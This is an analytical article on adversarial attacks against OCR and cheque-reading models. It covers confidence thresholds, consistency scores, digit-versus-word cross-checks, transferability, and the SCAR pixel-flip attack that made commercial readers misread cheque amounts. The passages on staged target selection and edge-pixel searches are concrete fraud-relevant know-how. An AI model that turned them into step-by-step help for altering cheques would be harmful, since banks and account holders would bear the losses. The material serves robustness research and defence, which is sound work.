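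Running several attacks can narrow the gap if the tester combines their results image by image. Suppose one attack fools the model only on the first of two images, and another only on the second. Each succeeds on 50% of the images, so someone reading a table of results would conclude that the worst case is 50%. An attacker who tries both on each image succeeds every time. With more attacks, the error can be much larger. If each of a hundred attacks works on a different one of a hundred images, each has a success rate of 1%, but together they succeed on every image. When testing a model that uses a confidence threshold, the tester should keep the most confident wrong reading that any of the attacks finds for each image.

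Goodfellow tried this on a digit recogniser trained to resist attacks. A search with 1,000 steps found more confident errors than one with 40, and combining the two with random noise did slightly better. Restarting the searches from several starting points helped further, so the recogniser looked best when it was tested with the weakest search.

Searches fall short partly because of softmax. In the linear example, the first flip raises the 7's probability by less than half a percentage point, from 0.25% to 0.67%. From a tie, the same flip raises it by 23 points. A search that follows changes in probability therefore gets little guidance on the images that the model reads most confidently, which are the ones it has to change most. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes that the usual gradient search, which uses a loss based on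 these probabilities, often makes models look more robust than they are. Biggio and Roli's objective and Carlini and Wagner's both use margins based on raw scores, which don't flatten out like this.

Some limits on the search hinder attackers too. Goodfellow mentions that a service may ban accounts that send many suspicious inputs, and that an attacker may have too little time to try many alterations. But an attacker with a copy of the model can test alterations privately and submit only the final image. An attacker without a copy may be able to train a substitute on similar data. Biggio and Roli report that attacks developed against such substitutes often worked on the original classifier as well.

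### When attacked images look more trustworthy than clean ones

Softmax confidence is good at picking out ordinary mistakes. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) measured how well it does this and how an attack affects it. They used 14 publicly available CIFAR-10 networks and tested each one three times with different samples of images.

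They used the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen clean image has a higher score than a randomly chosen attacked one. A value of 1 means the score separates the two groups perfectly, 0.5 is no better than chance, and 0 means every attacked image scores higher than every clean one.

Kalita and Singh first measured how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones on unaltered images. The AUROC was 0.920, meaning that when a correct answer was paired with a wrong one, the correct answer had the higher confidence 92% of the time. They then attacked the images with projected gradient descent, a standard method that repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make the correct answer less likely. After each step, it scales back any change that exceeds a set limit. The attack doesn't aim at a particular wrong answer, but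 it continues after the answer has changed, so the wrong answer ends up with very high confidence.

Confidence was compared with a consistency score, which measures whether an answer survives harmless changes to the image. The program makes six versions of the image, one each by rotating it two degrees, brightening it, raising its contrast, adding a little noise, blurring it and compressing it, and then classifies each version. The score is the average of the share of versions that keep the original answer and 1 minus the average change in confidence. If four of the six versions keep the answer and confidence changes by 0.2 on average, the score is (0.667 + 0.8)/2 = 0.73.

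| Largest change per pixel (out of 255) | AUROC of softmax confidence | AUROC of consistency score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.370 | 0.829 |
| 4 | 0.105 | 0.800 |
| 8 | 0.023 | 0.726 |

At the largest limit, the attacked image had the higher confidence in about 98% of pairs, so a confidence threshold would have flagged clean images more readily than attacked ones. The consistency score did better than both confidence and the logit margin in all 42 runs at every limit. A measure of how far the network's internal features moved under the same six changes did better still, at 0.89 to 0.94.

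With an AUROC of 0.023, reversing the rule to flag the readings with the highest confidence would catch this attack, but it would also send the clearest honest documents to a person. An attacker who knew about the reversed rule could avoid it by stopping as soon as confidence reached an ordinary level for a clean image.

Kalita and Singh also explain why confidence works so well on clean images. They proved that a change to an image can alter the model's answer only if the logit margin is at most √2 times the distance the raw scores move. On clean images, the six harmless changes moved the raw scores about equally far whether the answer was right or wrong, so the margin already contained nearly all the information the consistency test could provide. The test needs seven classifications instead of one, yet across all the model families in the study it was worse than confidence at finding ordinary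 errors. On the 14 CIFAR-10 networks, its AUROC was 0.904, against 0.920 for confidence.

An attack breaks this connection because it produces the margin artificially. The same inequality also limits the consistency test. A wrong answer with a margin of 3 stays the same under any harmless change that moves the raw scores by less than about 2.1. The larger the margin an attack produces, the harder the wrong answer is to change, which may be why the score's AUROC falls as the limit grows.

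The inequality also lets the operator certify that the six changes are unlikely to alter the answer, provided the margin is larger than a value worked out from other, unlabelled images. With the permitted risk set at 5%, the rule certified 23% of images, and 99% of those had correct answers, compared with 83% of the rest. The guarantee depends on new images resembling the ones used to set the value, and attacked images don't. The rule could certify a confident misreading because its margin is large.

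Kalita and Singh then tested four of the networks against an attacker who knew about the consistency score. This adaptive attack also tried to keep the wrong answer stable under the six changes, with a weight that set how much stability mattered.

| Largest change per pixel (out of 255) | Weight on stability | Attacks that changed the answer | AUROC of consistency score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
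| 4 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

With the highest weight, the attacked images looked more stable than clean ones, but few of the attacks still changed the answer. The middle rows should worry a defender more, because at a limit of 8 the attack still changed 86% of the answers while the score became much less reliable. Kalita and Singh don't claim that the consistency score is robust. They tried only this one adaptive objective, and a better one might do more damage.

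### Raising the threshold

Raising the threshold to catch confident errors would also have flagged many clean images on Kalita and Singh's networks. Suppose a threshold flags half of the attacked images. Every clean image it accepts has a higher confidence than every attacked image it flags, so half the share of clean images accepted can't exceed the AUROC. At the largest limit, the AUROC was 0.023, so the threshold could accept no more than 4.6% of clean images, and the operator would have to send more than 95% of them to a person for review. At the smallest limit, the same calculation requires reviewing at least 26% of clean images.

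A moderate threshold didn't help much either in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, 2022). An ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified only 0.22% of attacked images correctly. With a confidence threshold that kept 95% of the correctly classified clean images, its accuracy on the attacked images it accepted was 0.18%. Researchers often set the threshold this way, by the share of correctly classified clean images it rejects. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019), which retrains networks to give low confidence on altered images, allows the threshold to reject at most 1% of correctly classified clean images.

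Chow's bell curves show the same tradeoff for a simple recogniser. Raising the threshold from 0.98 to 0.9999 quadruples the reviews, from 151 to 619 per 1,000 honest characters. But the distance an attacker has to move a typical 4 grows by only about 45%, from 2.97 to 4.30 standard deviations. If a review costs $0.50, Chow's cost rule justifies a threshold of 0.9999 only if an error costs $5,000.

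Raising the threshold works when the attacker's budget is tight enough. In the linear example with a lead of 6 and a budget of eight flips, the wrong reading can reach a confidence of at most 0.88, so a threshold of 0.95 stops every attack on that document. *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer* (2020) reports a real case, in which an attack changed a single pixel in images of tissue to fool a network that scores them for mitosis, or cell division. Of 205 attacks on normal tissue, 173 raised the mitosis score above 0.5, but none raised it above 0.95.

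The same budget was much less restrictive in the other direction. Images that did show mitosis had an average score of 0.96 before the attack. Successful attacks lowered the score to a median of 0.1, and to 0.0001 in one case. If a low mitosis score counts as a confident reading of "normal", that last image would pass a threshold of 0.999. An operator who tested only the first direction could easily conclude that the threshold was safe.

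A defender can't choose the attacker's budget, which depends on how much alteration a person would overlook and how much survives the scanner. The invented strip for 401 had a budget of 30 flips under Balkanski and colleagues' rule, and an attacker could use all of them on the 4. If each flip moved the margin by 1, 16 flips would be enough to turn a lead of 6 for the correct digit into a lead of 10 for a wrong one, which passes a threshold of 0.9999. The threshold would stop this attack only if the attacker ran out of useful flips first, and a defender has to measure that on the recogniser in use.

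How often an attack passes the threshold can differ greatly between models. *JevBreak* (2026) attacked seven systems that make decisions from text and applied a threshold of 0.85 to all of them. An attacker could steer only 0.3% to 4.9% of confident decisions past the threshold on four systems, but about 20% on two others and nearly 90% on the last. The last figure was so high because that system's wrong answers had a typical confidence of 0.99. These systems don't read images, but the results show that a threshold tested on one model can be almost useless on another.

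Between 66% and 91% of the confident decisions under attack fell below 0.85 confidence even though the attack hadn't changed the answer. Therefore, an attacker who can't get a wrong answer accepted can still fill the review queue, and a higher threshold makes that easier.

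## How two readings of the same document are checked against each other

An attack can make a model read the digits on a $401 cheque as $701, with enough confidence to pass a high threshold. The cross-check compares that amount with a separate reading of the words "four hundred one" and flags the cheque if the two differ, so an attack on the digits alone fails, however confident the wrong reading is.

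BankersOnline's *Courtesy Amount Recognition (CAR)* (2025) explains that the digits on a cheque are there only for convenience. The first cheque-reading systems still relied on the digits alone, because they are faster and easier to read than handwritten words. Later systems also read the words, mainly to verify the digits.

### Comparing digits with words

The program has to turn the words into a number before it can compare the two amounts. Ahmad and Mahmoud (2013), in *Arabic Bank Check Processing*, describe the usual procedure, in which the program then accepts the cheque if the two numbers are equal and otherwise passes it to a person.

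Converting an amount from words to digits is fairly simple in English because the words come in the same order as the digits, but in German, 79 is *neunundsiebzig*, or "nine and seventy". Kaufmann and Bunke, in *A System for the Automated Reading of Check Amounts*, handled this for Swiss postal cheques with grammar rules that also record which word produced each digit. If the digits are read as 200 and the words as *dreihundert* (300), the program can trace the mismatch to the 2 and to *drei*.

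The comparison can also use the confidence of each digit. Weideman and O'Connor's *Method and apparatus for utilizing multiple data fields for character recognition*, a patent filed in 1991, describes a system that first compares the number of digits in the two readings and then compares the readings digit by digit. If the match is poor, the system tries to read the fields again, and it rejects the document after a set number of attempts.

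### Combining two lists of candidates

A program that requires the two top readings to match will flag many genuine cheques if its recognisers are weak. Kaufmann and Bunke's program therefore looks for an amount that appears in both recognisers' lists of likely candidates. They measured how often each list contained the right amount, using 1,500 real cheques. The last column below is the product of the other two rates, so it assumes the recognisers' errors are independent.

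| Candidates in each list | Digits: right amount listed | Words: right amount listed | Both, if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 79.3% | 71.9% | 57% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 84.4% | 72% |
| 5 | 87.1% | 87.5% | 76% |
| 10 | 87.7% | 88.8% | 78% |

Longer lists also make it more likely that both models' lists contain the same wrong amount. On 12.3% of cheques, the digit model's ten candidates did not include the right amount, so any match would have been an error.

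Kaufmann and Bunke also tried rereading words that caused a mismatch. If only a small part of the legal amount disagrees with the digits and the digit model's confidence is high, the program cuts out the mismatching word and passes it to a second word recogniser, which has no access to the digit reading. If the second recogniser's answer removes the mismatch, the program accepts the cheque. In *Detection and correction of recognition errors in check reading* (2000), they report that such corrections significantly increased the share of cheques accepted without raising the error rate.

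Many systems also need a single confidence for the combined reading. A simple method multiplies the two models' probabilities for each amount, then divides by the sum of all the products:

combined(a) = p_digits(a) × p_words(a) / sum of p_digits(b) × p_words(b) over all amounts b

This is correct if the models' errors are independent, all amounts are equally common and both fields state the same sum. The example below applies it to the $401 cheque, with invented scores for the words.

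| Amount | Digits | Words | Product | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $401 | 0.867 | 0.90 | 0.780 | 0.995 |
| $701 | 0.117 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| $407 | 0.016 | 0.08 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

Two moderately confident readings have become one very confident reading, which is reasonable because they agree. But the formula can hide a disagreement. Suppose an attacker alters only the digits, and the digit model now gives $701 a probability of 0.999 and $401 a probability of 0.001. The word model still gives $401 a probability of 0.95 and $701 a probability of 0.05. The combined confidence in $701 is 0.98, so a program that used only this number might accept the cheque. It should first check whether the two top readings match, and combine the scores only if they do. A low sum of the products is another warning sign. The sum is 0.78 in the table but only 0.05 after the attack.

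Global Bank's *About CAR/LAR* describes software that cross-checks a cheque's amount in figures against its amount in words and gives the result a single score. If the score meets the threshold, the software fills in the amount and moves on to the next cheque. If the score falls short by up to 10 points, the software fills in the amount but asks the user to verify it. If the score is lower still, the software leaves the box blank for the user to type the amount, so a tired reviewer can't simply confirm a suggested amount without looking at the cheque.

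### When one reading helps produce the other

Some systems let one reading guide the other, which improves their reading of genuine cheques but weakens the cross-check. The system in *Bankcheck recognition using cross validation between legal and courtesy amounts* (1997) reads the words first, then makes the digit reader choose from the possible amounts. It read 43.8% of cheques correctly, slightly below the 50% that banks wanted at the time, and made no errors.

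*Automatic Arabic Check Processing Using Deep Learning Techniques* (Elmajali, 2025) uses the digit and word readings of an amount to correct each other before comparing them. The digit model alone read 85% of courtesy amounts correctly, and the whole system reached a final verification accuracy of 78.5%. The corrections improved recognition significantly, but the readings are no longer independent when the program compares them. If an attacker made the digit model read $701, the correction step could shift the word reading towards $701 too.

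According to Tungsten Automation's *A2iA CheckReader*, the cheque reader of that name reads the amount in figures and the amount in words in independent processes so that it can detect a mismatch. This stops an error in one reading from spreading to the other, although an attacker can still alter both fields.

### Three kinds of cross-check

When a document gives the same number in digits and in words, a system can check one reading against the other. Weideman and O'Connor's patent extends this check to fields that a database links, such as a part number and a part description. Other cross-checks use two or more recognition engines on the same field, or an arithmetic rule that the numbers on a document must satisfy.

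| Cross-check | What the program compares | What an attacker must achieve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two fields | Two statements of one fact, such as digits and words | Alter both fields so that they give the same wrong reading |
| Several engines | Readings of the same ink | Alter one field so that enough engines make the same mistake |
| Arithmetic rule | Numbers that have to fit a formula | Alter one number, and at least one more so that the formula still holds |

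ROVER is a well-known method for combining the outputs of several engines. Fiscus (1997) developed it for speech recognition and described it in *A Post-Processing System to Yield Reduced Word Error Rates*, and researchers have since used it for handwriting. It lines up the outputs, allowing for missing or extra words, and then takes a vote at each position. The same method works with characters. Suppose three engines read the digits 401 as "01", "407" and "461". Lining up "01" with the last two digits of the other readings gives two votes for 4 in the first position, two for 0 in the second and two for 1 in the third. The result is 401, although no engine read the whole number correctly.

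Voting can correct errors that a strict agreement rule would only flag. But an attacker then has to fool only a majority of the engines, such as two out of three, rather than all of them.

Several fields in the machine-readable lines at the bottom of a passport's data page end in a check digit. For a date, it is calculated by multiplying the digits by 7, 3, 1, 7, 3 and 1 in turn, adding the results and keeping the last digit of the sum. For a birth date of 12 August 1974, written 740812, the sum is 49 + 12 + 0 + 56 + 3 + 2 = 122, so the check digit is 2. If the reader mistakes the 4 for a 7, the sum becomes 131 and the check fails. The check catches every error in a single digit, because 7, 3 and 1 have no factor in common with 10. A random combination of several errors passes about one time in ten.

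To get a wrong date past this rule, an attacker also has to make the reader misread the check digit, or change a second digit of the date so that the sum ends in 2 again. Another check digit covers several fields together, so the attacker usually has to make a further change.

On an invoice, the lines have to add up to the total. If the lines are $120 and $281 and the total is $401, an attacker who wants the total read as $701 also has to add $300 to a line, for example by making $120 read as $420. The rule doesn't protect fields outside the sum, such as the supplier's bank account number. Banks similarly check that the cheques in a deposit add up to its stated total, and the patent *Courtesy amount read and transaction balancing system* combines this check with automatic reading.

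All these rules use only what is on the document. Comparing a cheque with the issuer's records adds information that an altered image can't change.

### What agreement is worth when errors are honest

Suppose the digit model and the word model each misread 2% of cheques, and that their errors are independent. Both are wrong on 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of cheques, or one in 2,500. Most of these pairs of errors give different amounts, so the program still flags them. If the two wrong amounts match in one case in 20, the share of cheques with an undetected error is

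0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.00002, or one in 50,000

One model alone would let through one error in every 50 cheques. The cross-check reduces that a thousandfold but flags about 4% of cheques. *Industrial bank check processing* (Gorski, Anisimov and Augustin, 2001) reported that A2iA's reader processed more than 10 million documents a day. At that volume, the cross-check would reduce undetected errors from 200,000 a day to 200.

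A majority vote among three engines flags far fewer cheques than the two-model rule but accepts more wrong amounts. If the engines have the same 2% error rate and the same one-in-20 chance that any two errors match, the vote accepts a wrong amount on about 6 cheques in 100,000, compared with 2 under the two-model rule. It flags only about 110 cheques in 100,000, compared with almost 4,000.

There is some reason to expect errors in digits and words to be nearly independent. *Automatic Recognition of Legal Amounts on Indian Bank Cheques* gives the general view that the mistakes people make in writing the two forms are highly uncorrelated. Kaufmann and Bunke say that the digits a recogniser typically confuses don't usually correspond to the words it typically confuses. For example, a 4 may resemble a 7, but "four" looks little like "seven".

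Even so, a bad scan can affect the whole cheque. If the word model is wrong on 20% of the cheques that the digit model misreads, instead of 2%, the rate of undetected errors rises to one in 5,000. Engines that read the same field are likely to share more errors, because the same smudge or badly formed digit can mislead them all.

### When one person chooses both errors

The general form of the calculation has three factors:

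P(digits wrong) × P(words wrong, given that the digits are wrong) × P(same amount, given that both are wrong)

For accidental errors these were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.05. Under attack, the last becomes 1, because the attacker picks a single target reading for both fields. The first two become the success rates of the attacks on the two models, which have little to do with how often the models misread ordinary cheques.

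Suppose an attacker can make the digit model give a chosen wrong amount on 80% of cheques, and the word model on 50%. If success on one field doesn't depend on success on the other, both attacks work on 40% of cheques, which is 20,000 times the rate of one in 50,000 without an attack. This calculation still multiplies two rates, but they are the attacks' success rates instead of the models' 2% error rates.

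The attacker can also try again with another target. If each target has a one in ten chance of working on both fields, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten targets has a 65% chance that at least one works.

Requiring the two readings to agree makes the attack harder. The attacker has to alter both fields within the pixel budget, and the amount that is easiest to produce in one field may be hard to produce in the other. Balkanski and colleagues, who attacked both fields of a cheque at once, point out that the two models' lists of possible amounts may have only the correct one in common. An attacker who sees only those lists gets no score for an amount that is missing from one of them, and so can't easily tell whether a change is helping. Models also misread digits and words in different ways, which makes ordinary errors unlikely to match and hinders the attacker too.

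### Why one alteration can fool two models

When several engines read the same field, an attacker may not need access to all of them, because an alteration made for one model often causes errors in another. This tendency, called transferability, is why an attack developed on a substitute model can work on the original.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, measure transfer by the attacked model's loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. For small changes, they show that the loss rises by approximately

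size of the change × sensitivity of the attacked model × cos θ

The sensitivity is the length of the attacked model's gradient, which measures how strongly each pixel affects the loss. θ is the angle between that gradient and the substitute model's. If the two models respond to the same pixels in the same way, the cosine is 1 and the attack works as well as one with full access. The same change has half the effect at a cosine of 0.5 and almost none at 0.

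Another factor is how much the substitute's loss varies with the examples it is trained on. If it varies a lot, the attack may exploit a peculiarity of that substitute that the attacked model doesn't share.

The linear recogniser from the previous section shows why confidence-maximising attacks should transfer better. The correct digit, 4, starts with a lead of 6 over the digit 7, and each flipped pixel reduces that lead by 1. Suppose a second engine starts with the same lead, but each of the same flips reduces it by only 0.6.

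| Pixels flipped | First engine | Second engine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 7, confidence 0.73 | 4, confidence 0.86 |
| 9 | 7, confidence 0.95 | 4, confidence 0.65 |
| 11 | 7, confidence 0.993 | 7, confidence 0.65 |
| 15 | 7, confidence 0.9999 | 7, confidence 0.95 |

A minimum-change attack stops at seven flips, when the two engines still give different readings. If the attacker keeps raising the first engine's confidence, the second engine's reading eventually changes too, even though the attacker never queries it. At 15 flips, the image passes the cross-check and a confidence threshold of 0.95 on each engine.

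Demontis and colleagues accept earlier work's finding that high-confidence attacks transfer better than minimum-change attacks. Their experiments used only high-confidence attacks, so they measure which substitute models work best but not the advantage over minimum-change attacks.

The models were trained to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using 5,900 images for the attacked model, another 5,900 for the substitute and 1,000 for testing. The experiment ran ten times with different splits of the data. It used a simple and a complex version of six learning methods, including neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees). The attacker never queried the attacked model. The attack could spread its change over the whole greyscale image, but the change could be no greater in length than flipping 25 pixels completely.

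Simple substitutes transferred better in separate tests of the five methods that the attack could use as substitutes, with each p-value below 0.01. With only ten runs, a two-sided binomial test gives a p-value that low only if the simple version did better in all ten. Substitutes trained on a fifth of the data, 1,180 images, led to similar error rates in the attacked models, so an attacker may need only a small collection of similar documents.

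Some of the vulnerability they found depends on greyscale. One decision tree classified a digit by whether a single pixel was above 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack changed that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Converting the image to black and white would normally erase such a change. Their experiment with malicious Android apps is closer to black-and-white images, because it described each app by 5,000 yes-or-no features, of which the attacker could switch on at most 30. Random forests were much more robust in that experiment, but attacks built on simple substitute models still transferred better.

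The digit experiment probably overstates the danger to a cross-check on cheque amounts. It used only two classes, so any two models that misread an image had to give the same wrong answer. Two engines that misread a cheque can still disagree, one giving $701 and the other $901, and the program then flags the cheque. To avoid the flag, an attack that makes one engine read a chosen amount must make the other read that amount too.

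A defender can use the same analysis to choose engines. With access to both models, the defender can calculate the cosine between the models' gradients on ordinary test images, without simulating an attack. A low value suggests that an alteration made for one engine will have less effect on the other. Demontis and colleagues caution that this is only a relative measure, because transfer also depends on how sensitive the attacked model is. An attacker with access to both engines can avoid relying on transfer by searching directly for a single alteration that fools both.

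When one model reads the digits and another reads the legal amount, which is written in words, an attack on the digits does not transfer to the second model. Flipping pixels in the digits leaves the words unchanged, so the word model still reads "four hundred one". The attacker has to make a second alteration, designed for the word model, that produces the same target amount. Comparing two fields is therefore usually a stronger test than running a second engine on the same field, provided that neither reading influences the other.

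## The 2020 attack on commercial cheque readers

Balkanski and colleagues tried to make cheque-reading software misread both amounts on a cheque as the same wrong number. Most of the major US banks used this software to read cheques deposited by phone. The researchers had licensed it, so they could submit as many images as they could pay for. All six were at Robust Intelligence, a company that also applied for a patent on ways to detect such attacks, so they had a commercial interest in the problem.

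### One objective for two models

The attacker has to choose an altered cheque image, x′, and a wrong amount, t, that both models will read. If p_digits and p_words are the two models' confidence in t, the problem is:

- maximise p_digits(t) + p_words(t)
- subject to: t is not the true amount, t is the top reading of both models, and distance(x, x′) ≤ k

Requiring t to be the top reading of both models gets the cheque past the cross-check. Maximising the sum helps it pass the confidence threshold, and the pixel budget k keeps the changes small enough for a person to overlook.

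The sum only roughly matches the threshold rule. Suppose one altered cheque gives the target a confidence of 0.98 in the digits and 0.55 in the words, and another gives it 0.75 in both. The first has the higher sum (1.53 against 1.50), but a bank that requires 0.70 from each model would flag it and accept the second. A bank that merges the two scores would favour the first, which scores 0.98 against 0.90 under the previous section's formula for combining readings, assuming a single rival amount. A threshold on each field is therefore harder to satisfy than the same threshold on a merged score, because a very confident digit reading can't compensate for a doubtful word reading.

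### Searching one pixel at a time

The basic search works on a single recogniser. It flips one pixel, records how far the confidence in the correct reading falls, and flips the pixel back. After trying every pixel, it keeps the flip that lowered the confidence most and starts another round from the altered image. It stops when the reading changes or the budget runs out. This is called a greedy search because it picks the best flip in each round without accounting for later rounds.

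For a digit image of 784 pixels, each round takes 784 queries, so seven flips take about 5,500. That is far fewer than the 3.5 × 10¹⁶ ways to flip seven pixels, but still a lot to send to a service that charges for each query. Larger images need many more. The handwritten amounts in one of the experiments had about 50,000 pixels each, most of them blank paper.

The full version of the attack, called SCAR, tests only pixels on the edges of strokes. A black or white pixel counts as an edge pixel if at least one of its eight neighbours is the opposite colour. This restriction makes the changes less visible and saves queries, since the search can ignore blank paper and the inside of thick strokes.

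The researchers saved more queries because pixels that strongly affect the reading tend to be next to each other, and a pixel that matters in one round usually still matters in the next. In one example, they needed five pixel flips to change the reading of a printed image of the word "idle". In each round, a small group of pixels accounted for most of the drop in the recogniser's confidence. The researchers were surprised that flipping most of the other pixels made it more confident in "idle".

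A document reader can do well on tests that add random specks to sample pages and still be easy to fool by changing a few chosen pixels, because most random pixel flips either do nothing or help the correct reading.

### Digits, letters and printed words

Before turning to cheques, the researchers attacked simpler recognisers. They trained five kinds of model on black-and-white versions of the MNIST digits and on lowercase letters from EMNIST, a similar collection of handwritten characters. They took ten correctly read images per class, for a total of 100 digits and 260 letters. They compared SCAR and the plain greedy search with two older methods, SimBA and Pointwise. SimBA picks pixels at random and keeps a flip if it lowers confidence in the correct reading. Pointwise adds random specks until the model misreads the image, then removes as many as it can without restoring the correct reading.

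| Attack | Digit network misreads | Letter network misreads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SimBA | about 40% | about 65% |
| Pointwise | about 85% | about 98% |
| Plain greedy search | close to 100% | close to 100% |
| SCAR | close to 100% | close to 100% |

The two networks read 99% of digits and 94% of letters correctly when the images were unaltered. The plain greedy search made the digit network misread 80% of the images by flipping at most seven of the 784 pixels in each. SCAR needed slightly more flips but far fewer queries. SimBA's results stopped improving with more queries because it had used up its allowed flips on pixels that had little effect.

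These tests counted any wrong reading as a success, whatever its confidence. The results show how easily an attacker can change what a recogniser reads, but a confidence threshold might still have flagged many of the altered images.

The researchers next attacked a network they had trained on courtesy amounts of two to eight digits, cut from a Uruguayan bank's real cheques. The network's precision of 85.7% would have won a 2014 competition on the same data. The attacks did about as well as they had on single digits, except for SimBA, whose success rate fell below 20%. Its random flips were spread across the digits, so no single digit changed enough for the network to misread it.

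Printed text was also vulnerable, even though its letters are more regular than handwriting. Tesseract, the open-source OCR program that Song and Shmatikov had attacked with full access, read 96.5% of 1,000 printed four-letter words correctly. Balkanski and colleagues attacked 100 of the correctly read words using only Tesseract's scores. They counted an attack as successful only if the new reading was a different word in an English dictionary. Flipping one pixel was enough for around half of the words.

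In the researchers' full list of results, SCAR changed 76 of the 100 words. It turned "hail" into "fail", "race" into "rate" and "omen" into "men", but failed to change "soft", "pure" and "news". The researchers suggest that SCAR did worse here than on digits because many letter combinations aren't words, so the nearest valid misreading may be several letters away. Legal amounts have some of this protection, since only number words are valid, but courtesy amounts have none, because changing any digit of an amount like 401 almost always gives another valid amount.

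Tesseract also rejected some heavily altered images without reading them, and the researchers counted those attacks as failures. A document program could flag the page when this happens. The researchers don't report Tesseract's confidence in the new readings of the words that did change. Its average confidence in correctly read words was 0.906 before the attack, so a threshold of 0.90 would already have sent some of those words to a person for review.

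### Why provably robust classifiers don't protect real readers

Seven flips is far fewer than the 166 in the theorem described earlier, which concerns the most robust image in each class. The proof uses a classifier unlike a document reader. It gives each class a template, a random pattern of black and white pixels, and assigns an image to the class whose template it matches best. Two random patterns differ at about half of their pixels, so an image identical to its own template has to change at about a quarter of its pixels before another template matches it equally well. Far fewer flips separate a handwritten 4 from a 7, because both are mostly blank paper and may share a long stroke. A useful recogniser also has to accept thousands of ways of writing a 4, some of which look a little like a 7.

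Balkanski and colleagues prove a second theorem about typical images instead of the best ones. For images of d pixels, there is a two-class classifier for which a random image in either class withstands √d/8 flips on average. For 784 pixels, that is only 3.5. The classifier in the proof decides whether more than half of the pixels are white, and a random image is meaningless noise, so the guarantee doesn't extend to images of writing. They also show that SCAR needs a number of flips proportional to the size of the image on some simple classifiers. These results rule out an attack that is certain to work on every possible model with only a few flips. They don't help a bank, which needs to know how its own recogniser responds to the cheques it receives.

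### Choosing an amount that both models can misread

On an unaltered cheque, both models usually assign such high confidence to the true amount that other amounts have tiny scores or don't appear in the output. An attacker who picked $701 at the start might therefore have no score to guide the search.

The attack therefore works in stages. It first runs an untargeted search on each field, which lowers confidence in the true amount and brings other amounts onto the lists. It then compares the lists and picks a target. Finally, it runs a targeted search on each field, keeping the flips that most increase confidence in that target. The example below uses invented scores for the $401 cheque after the first stage.

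| Amount | Digit model | Word model | Lower of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $401 (true amount) | 0.27 | 0.30 | not eligible |
| $407 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| $461 | not listed | 0.47 | 0 |
| $701 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Both models now misread the cheque, but the digit model's top reading is $407 and the word model's is $461, so the cross-check would flag it. To choose the target, the attack takes the lower of the two models' scores for each wrong amount and picks the amount whose lower score is highest. Here that is $701, although neither model ranks it first. Adding the scores would have selected $407 instead (0.51 against 0.45 for $701), even though the word model's score for $407 is close to zero.

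The software's own scores determine the target, so an attacker who follows this procedure can't choose the amount. The rule also ignores how much the amount changes. Besides the $401 cheque, Balkanski and colleagues show cheques for $562, $72 and $2 that the software read as $862, $92 and $3. Each counts as one success, although the errors are $300, $20 and $1. In all four examples, the attack changed one digit and the matching number word. On the $401 cheque, it made the word model read "four" as "seven", although the two words don't look much alike.

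### The results on 111 cheques

The attack succeeded on 19 of 111 cheques (17.1%). On each of the 19, both models gave the same wrong amount. If the 111 cheques were a random sample of those the software reads, the true success rate would probably be between 11% and 25% (a 95% confidence interval). The researchers don't say how they selected the cheques, name the suppliers or give separate results for each product, so the rate for any one bank's system could be outside that range.

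The researchers call a misreading high-confidence if both models give the wrong amount a confidence of at least 50%, and they report that 76.5% of the successful attacks met this standard. That can't be a share of 19 cheques, since 14 of 19 is 73.7% and 15 of 19 is 78.9%. It matches 13 of 17, so it may come from a slightly different set of cheques, but the researchers don't explain it. The discrepancy makes little practical difference. Multiplying the two published rates gives about 13% of all the cheques they attacked, and 13, 14 or 15 high-confidence successes would give between 11.7% and 13.5%.

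| Average for high-confidence successes | Digits | Words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pixels flipped | 11.77 | 14.85 |
| Queries | 1,615 | 8,757 |
| Queries per flipped pixel | 137 | 590 |

The two fields together took about 27 flips on an image 1,000 pixels wide. The words needed slightly more flips than the digits, but over five times as many queries. An amount in words is longer than the same amount in digits, so it has more edge pixels to test in each round. The limited set of valid number words may also have made useful flips harder to find.

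These averages leave out the failed attacks and the low-confidence successes. The failed attacks may have used more flips and queries, or may have stopped early because there was no usable target.

### What the threshold would have stopped

A 50% confidence threshold is very lenient for a payment. If a model lists only two amounts, its top reading always has at least 50% confidence, but with more amounts it can have less. About a quarter of the successful attacks produced a reading below 50% on at least one field, so even this threshold would have flagged those cheques. Low confidence is to be expected from attacks that only just change a reading.

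AWS suggests a confidence threshold of 90% or higher for financial decisions. Balkanski and colleagues give no success rate at that level. A 90% threshold on each field can't accept more of these altered cheques than a 50% threshold did, so the success rate at 90% would be at most about 13% and could be close to zero.

Both models read the $401 cheque as $701 with at least 80% confidence, so the misreading would pass the starting threshold of 0.8 in AWS's sample document system, but it might not pass a threshold of 0.9. The patent application *Detection and Mitigation of Cyber Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, 2021) gives a confidence of 0.909 for a $401 cheque misread as $701, and describes most such software as merging the two fields' scores into one. If 0.909 is a merged score, the confidence on each field could be somewhat lower. For example,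 two readings of 0.80 combine to 0.94 when there is only one other possible amount.

A score of 0.909 is far below the 99.8% threshold that Chow's rule gave earlier for a $300 error, so a bank that followed the rule would have sent the cheque to a person, along with every unaltered cheque that scored below the threshold. The researchers don't report the scores of unaltered cheques, so readers can't work out how many extra reviews a given threshold would cause or draw the curve of successes against failures that Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot proposed.

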